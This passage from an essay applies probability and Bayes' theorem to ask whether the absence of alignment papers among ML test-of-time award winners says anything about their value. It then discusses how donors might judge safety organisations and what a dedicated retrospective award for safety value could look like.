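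(1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 2%, the chance of no alignment winner in 24 awards is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so unbiased selectors would produce a record like the real one more often than not. The table gives this chance for other values of s. Its last column shows how many awards without an alignment winner it would take for the chance to fall below 5%, a common threshold for calling a result surprising.

| Share of serious candidates (s) | Chance of no alignment winner in 24 awards | Awards needed to get below 5% |
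|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 93% | 998 |
| 2% | 62% | 149 |
| 5% | 29% | 59 |
| 10% | 8% | 29 |

At three awards a year, 149 awards would take about 50 years.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a certain side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for trials with more than 30 patients: if none of n patients had the side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Twenty-four awards are slightly too few for this rule, but the exact calculation gives a similar limit of about 12%. So if we knew nothing about the candidates, we couldn't rule out that alignment papers had a 12% chance of each award.

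The real awards don't fit the assumptions behind these calculations well. Serious candidates don't have equal chances, since a paper competing with AlexNet or Adam is much less likely to win than one in a weak year. The awards aren't fully independent either. The same program chairs chose both of ICLR's winners in 2026, and selectors at different conferences probably have similar tastes. Shared tastes make a long run without an alignment winner more likely. For example, suppose alignment papers are equally likely to have a 4% chance of winning each award or no chance of winning any. The average chance per award is still 2%, but the probability of no alignment winner in 24 awards rises from 62% to 69%.

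The most doubtful assumption is that s was the same every year. Very few alignment papers were old enough to be eligible for these awards. If an award had no serious alignment candidate, it would have gone to another kind of paper whatever the selectors thought of alignment, so n should exclude it. If s was 2% for four of the awards and zero for the other 20, the chance of no alignment winner was 0.98⁴, or 92%.

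The record of awards will remain weak evidence for a long time. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* puts safety's share of accepted papers at 0.3% for 2019, rising to 8.3% for 2026. Papers from those years come up for awards from 2029 to 2036. If safety papers have the same share of serious candidates, and the conferences give three awards a year, the chance that none of the 24 awards goes to a safety paper is about 49%. If the share then stayed at 8.3%, the chance that no safety paper had yet won would not fall below 5% until about 2045. It would take longer to fall that far for alignment research in the strict sense, which is only part of what the study counts as safety.

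Wider safety research has done better, with two winners. If it also made up 2% of serious candidates, it would win two or more of 24 awards only about 8% of the time. Its share may well have been higher than 2%, but these two awards are not evidence that selectors avoid papers about harm.

### A single paper

We can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out what we can infer about a paper from an award. We start with a *prior*, the probability we would give the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. We then ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and if it were false.

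Here the hypothesis is that a paper is highly valuable for safety, and the evidence is that it won an award. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 20% of safety papers are highly valuable, that each of those has a 1 in 500 chance of an award, and that each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Out of 10,000 papers,

- 2,000 are highly valuable, and 4 of them win awards
- 8,000 are not, and 8 of them win awards

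Four of the 12 winners are highly valuable, so an award raises the probability that a paper is highly valuable from 20% to about 33%. Of the 9,988 papers without an award, 1,996 are highly valuable, which is still about 20%.

There is a shortcut that uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*:

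odds after the award = odds before × (chance of an award if valuable ÷ chance of an award if not)

The old odds are 20/80, or 1/4. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives new odds of 1/2, or one to two, which is a probability of about 33%.

Doctors use the same calculation to interpret screening tests. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease who test positive. If we treat the award as a test for valuable papers, its sensitivity in this example is 0.2%, so it misses 499 of every 500 valuable papers. Not winning such an award is almost no evidence that a paper lacks value.

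The result depends on the chances we assume, as these other invented cases show. Each starts from the same prior of 20%.

| Chance of an award if highly valuable | Chance if not | Probability after an award | Probability after no award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 20% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 56% | 12% |

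In the third case an award is evidence *against* high value, which is possible if influence and safety value diverge enough. In the last case awards are common, as they might be among papers already on a shortlist, and this is the only case where we can infer much from a loss.

The chances in the main example are roughly right for the older cohorts. NeurIPS accepted 679 papers in 2017 and will probably give one or two of them an award. The three conferences accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. If they give that cohort four awards, the average paper's chance will be about 1 in 3,000, and the lack of an award will mean even less than it does now.

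*Go Wide, Go Deep* found that winners are often the most-cited papers of their year, so whether a paper won adds less information than these figures suggest for anyone who already knows its citation count. If a paper has far more citations than any other in its cohort, we could have predicted its award, and counting both as evidence counts much of the same information twice.

Bayes' theorem also applies to the suspicion that selectors never honour alignment papers. If that were true, the chance of no alignment winner would be 100%, compared with 62% if selectors were unbiased and the share were 2%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.62, or about 1.6, so someone who at first thought the suspicion 20% likely should raise that to about 29%. With a share of 0.3%, the probability rises only to 21%.

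### Judging an organisation

Donors usually have to choose between organisations, and an award is weaker evidence about an organisation than about a paper, partly because it comes so late. A group founded in 2021 cannot win a test-of-time award before about 2031, and a donor who waited for one would miss the years when the group most needed money.

The people who did the work may have left the organisation by the time it wins an award. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the alignment paper that is eligible in 2027, came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were at OpenAI when they wrote it, had both left by 2021, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic. If the paper wins, OpenAI could fairly list the award among its achievements, but the award would be little evidence about the researchers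 OpenAI employs now.

Several organisations can also claim the same paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tried to identify the organisations behind each safety paper, and the results depended heavily on the counting method. Google DeepMind had 42 papers counting only those it appeared to have led, but 107 counting every paper with a DeepMind affiliation. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, had the most on the first count, with 48. It was credited even when a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. The funder Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. A fellow's prize-winning paper could therefore count in favour of a company, a university, a fellowship and a foundation, although a donation to each would pay for something different.

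Most safety papers have no such connection. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text the researchers could get, about 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on their list, though they estimate they missed around 10% of the affiliations. The share of safety papers with such a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. A future award for safety research may well go to university researchers who are not asking these donors for money.

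Some organisations do work that seldom reaches the conferences. Besides the few papers on control, the study found eight on strategy and forecasting, five on model organisms (AI systems that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it) and three on biological risks. A group that specialises in any of these subjects could do excellent work for ten years without having a paper eligible for an award.

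Organisations that want donations may be especially likely to fall into this gap. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* spent a week sorting safety organisations by what an outside donor could easily find online, and identified six that were actively seeking donations. The listed organisations did a lot of theory, which the post attributed to companies being better able to afford the computing for experiments on large models. Theory is also the kind of alignment research that tends to appear on forums, and forum posts cannot win these awards.

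Even with a perfect record of an organisation's past achievements, a donor would not know what another donation would add. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to estimate this directly. Its author works for FutureSearch, which makes the AI forecasting tool used. The tool estimated the chances of success for 18 safety proposals if the donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or the full amount.

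To count as a success, a project had to lead a named outsider to do something that took effort or carried risk, recorded in public documents, by the end of 2028. Passing citations did not count. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, a leading AI company or a government safety institute had to document its use of the tools in an official evaluation. For the campaign group ControlAI, a sitting member of parliament had to sign a public statement.

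One proposal was to support journalism, with success measured by citations in two official government proceedings. The tool estimated the chance of success at 78% with no donation, 79% with $50,000 and 81% with $171,000. By these estimates, the project was likely to succeed and the donation would make little difference. The 2028 deadline for the forecasts has not yet passed, and the author left out proposals that did not suit the measure, such as those for community spaces. Still, the method estimates how much difference a donation would make, which a donor needs to know and a test-of-time award doesn't measure.

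A donor can reasonably use an award as a reason to read a paper and find out where its authors work now. Marking down an organisation for not having an award would be a mistake.

### An award for safety value

Donors could learn more from a retrospective award designed to inform them. Such an award would have to accept work from outside conference proceedings, including preprints, forum posts, evaluations and datasets. ACL's award already partly meets this requirement because it is open to workshop papers. Wider eligibility would make nominations more important, because selectors could no longer start from one conference's list of papers.

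Comparing subjects by raw citations would be unfair, so the award would need another way to draw up a shortlist. Among the 72 winners in *CausalCite*, papers from computer vision averaged 7,238 citations and those from language processing averaged 1,785, although their average influence on each follow-up paper was almost the same by the study's measure. If selectors took the leading work from each area of safety, a small area such as control would at least be considered.

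The award would also need evidence that people had changed what they did. Nominators could supply the kind of documents FutureSearch looked for, such as an official evaluation that used the method or a regulation based on the finding. But warnings that developers heeded leave few such documents, so selectors would have to ask developers directly which work had changed their plans, and perhaps promise confidentiality. *CausalCite* used an existing dataset in which researchers had answered a similar question by marking the references that significantly influenced their own papers. Ordinary citation counts agreed with their answers 71% of the time, and *CausalCite*'s measure agreed 80% of the time, so asking the people who used the work brings out information that the counts miss.

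A stated criterion on harm is the least common of these features. The Web Conference's *Call for Nominations for the Seoul Test of Time Award* asks for lasting "scientific, technical, industrial, or social impact". This is broader than the machine learning criteria, but a paper that made fraud easier would also have a social impact. A safety award could require that the work probably reduced the chance or severity of serious harm, compared with what would have happened without it. Selectors would have to judge who else was close to the same result and whether the work also made dangerous systems easier to build. They would often be unsure, so the award statement could say how confident they were.

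A wait of about three years might suit the field better than ten. Developers would still remember what they had planned to do before they read a paper, and donors could use the result while the team was still together. But selectors might reward fashion. *CausalCite* gives some idea of how much less closely early judgments track influence. Its measure of influence correlated at only 0.35 with best-paper awards, which judges give when a paper is new, compared with 0.64 for test-of-time awards. Organisers could limit the damage by judging the same work again after ten years. The Seoul award would allow something similar, since its 2027 call accepts any of the conference's research papers from 2017 or earlier.

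*AI safety prizes*, a 2026 post on paying for research after it succeeds, suggests annual prizes for the best safety papers but doubts whether judging them would be a good use of the many hours it would take experts. Prizes work best when a solution is easy to check, as with a device that shows what a data centre's chips are being used for. Progress in alignment is much harder to check. The post also suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside the leading AI companies, because cash is more likely to motivate those researchers. This would suit donors, who are mostly choosing among outside groups, but those prizes would exclude safety work done at the companies. One reader proposed a "Nobel prize for AI safety" that would mainly confer prestige, with a trusted panel choosing the year's best research, policy work and community building.

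The annual review at LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of alignment writing, already has several of these features. Members consider posts one to two years after publication and can nominate preprints and blog posts from elsewhere, according to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. They vote on which posts to consider, write reviews for a month and then vote again. The instructions, in *Are we full of bullshit?*, encourage reviewers to describe how a post changed their plans. Members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and the review honoured 50, about 1 in 97 of the total, according to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*.

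Only 363 members voted and 94 wrote reviews, and votes from members with a higher standing on the site counted for more. The result shows what regular readers found useful, which may differ from what made AI safer, and the review covers many subjects besides AI. One commenter objected that the review does not try to find popular posts that turned out to be false, and proposed a separate vote for the worst posts. Another pointed out that the rules discourage members from reviewing bad posts, because a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote and even a critical first review helps it qualify.
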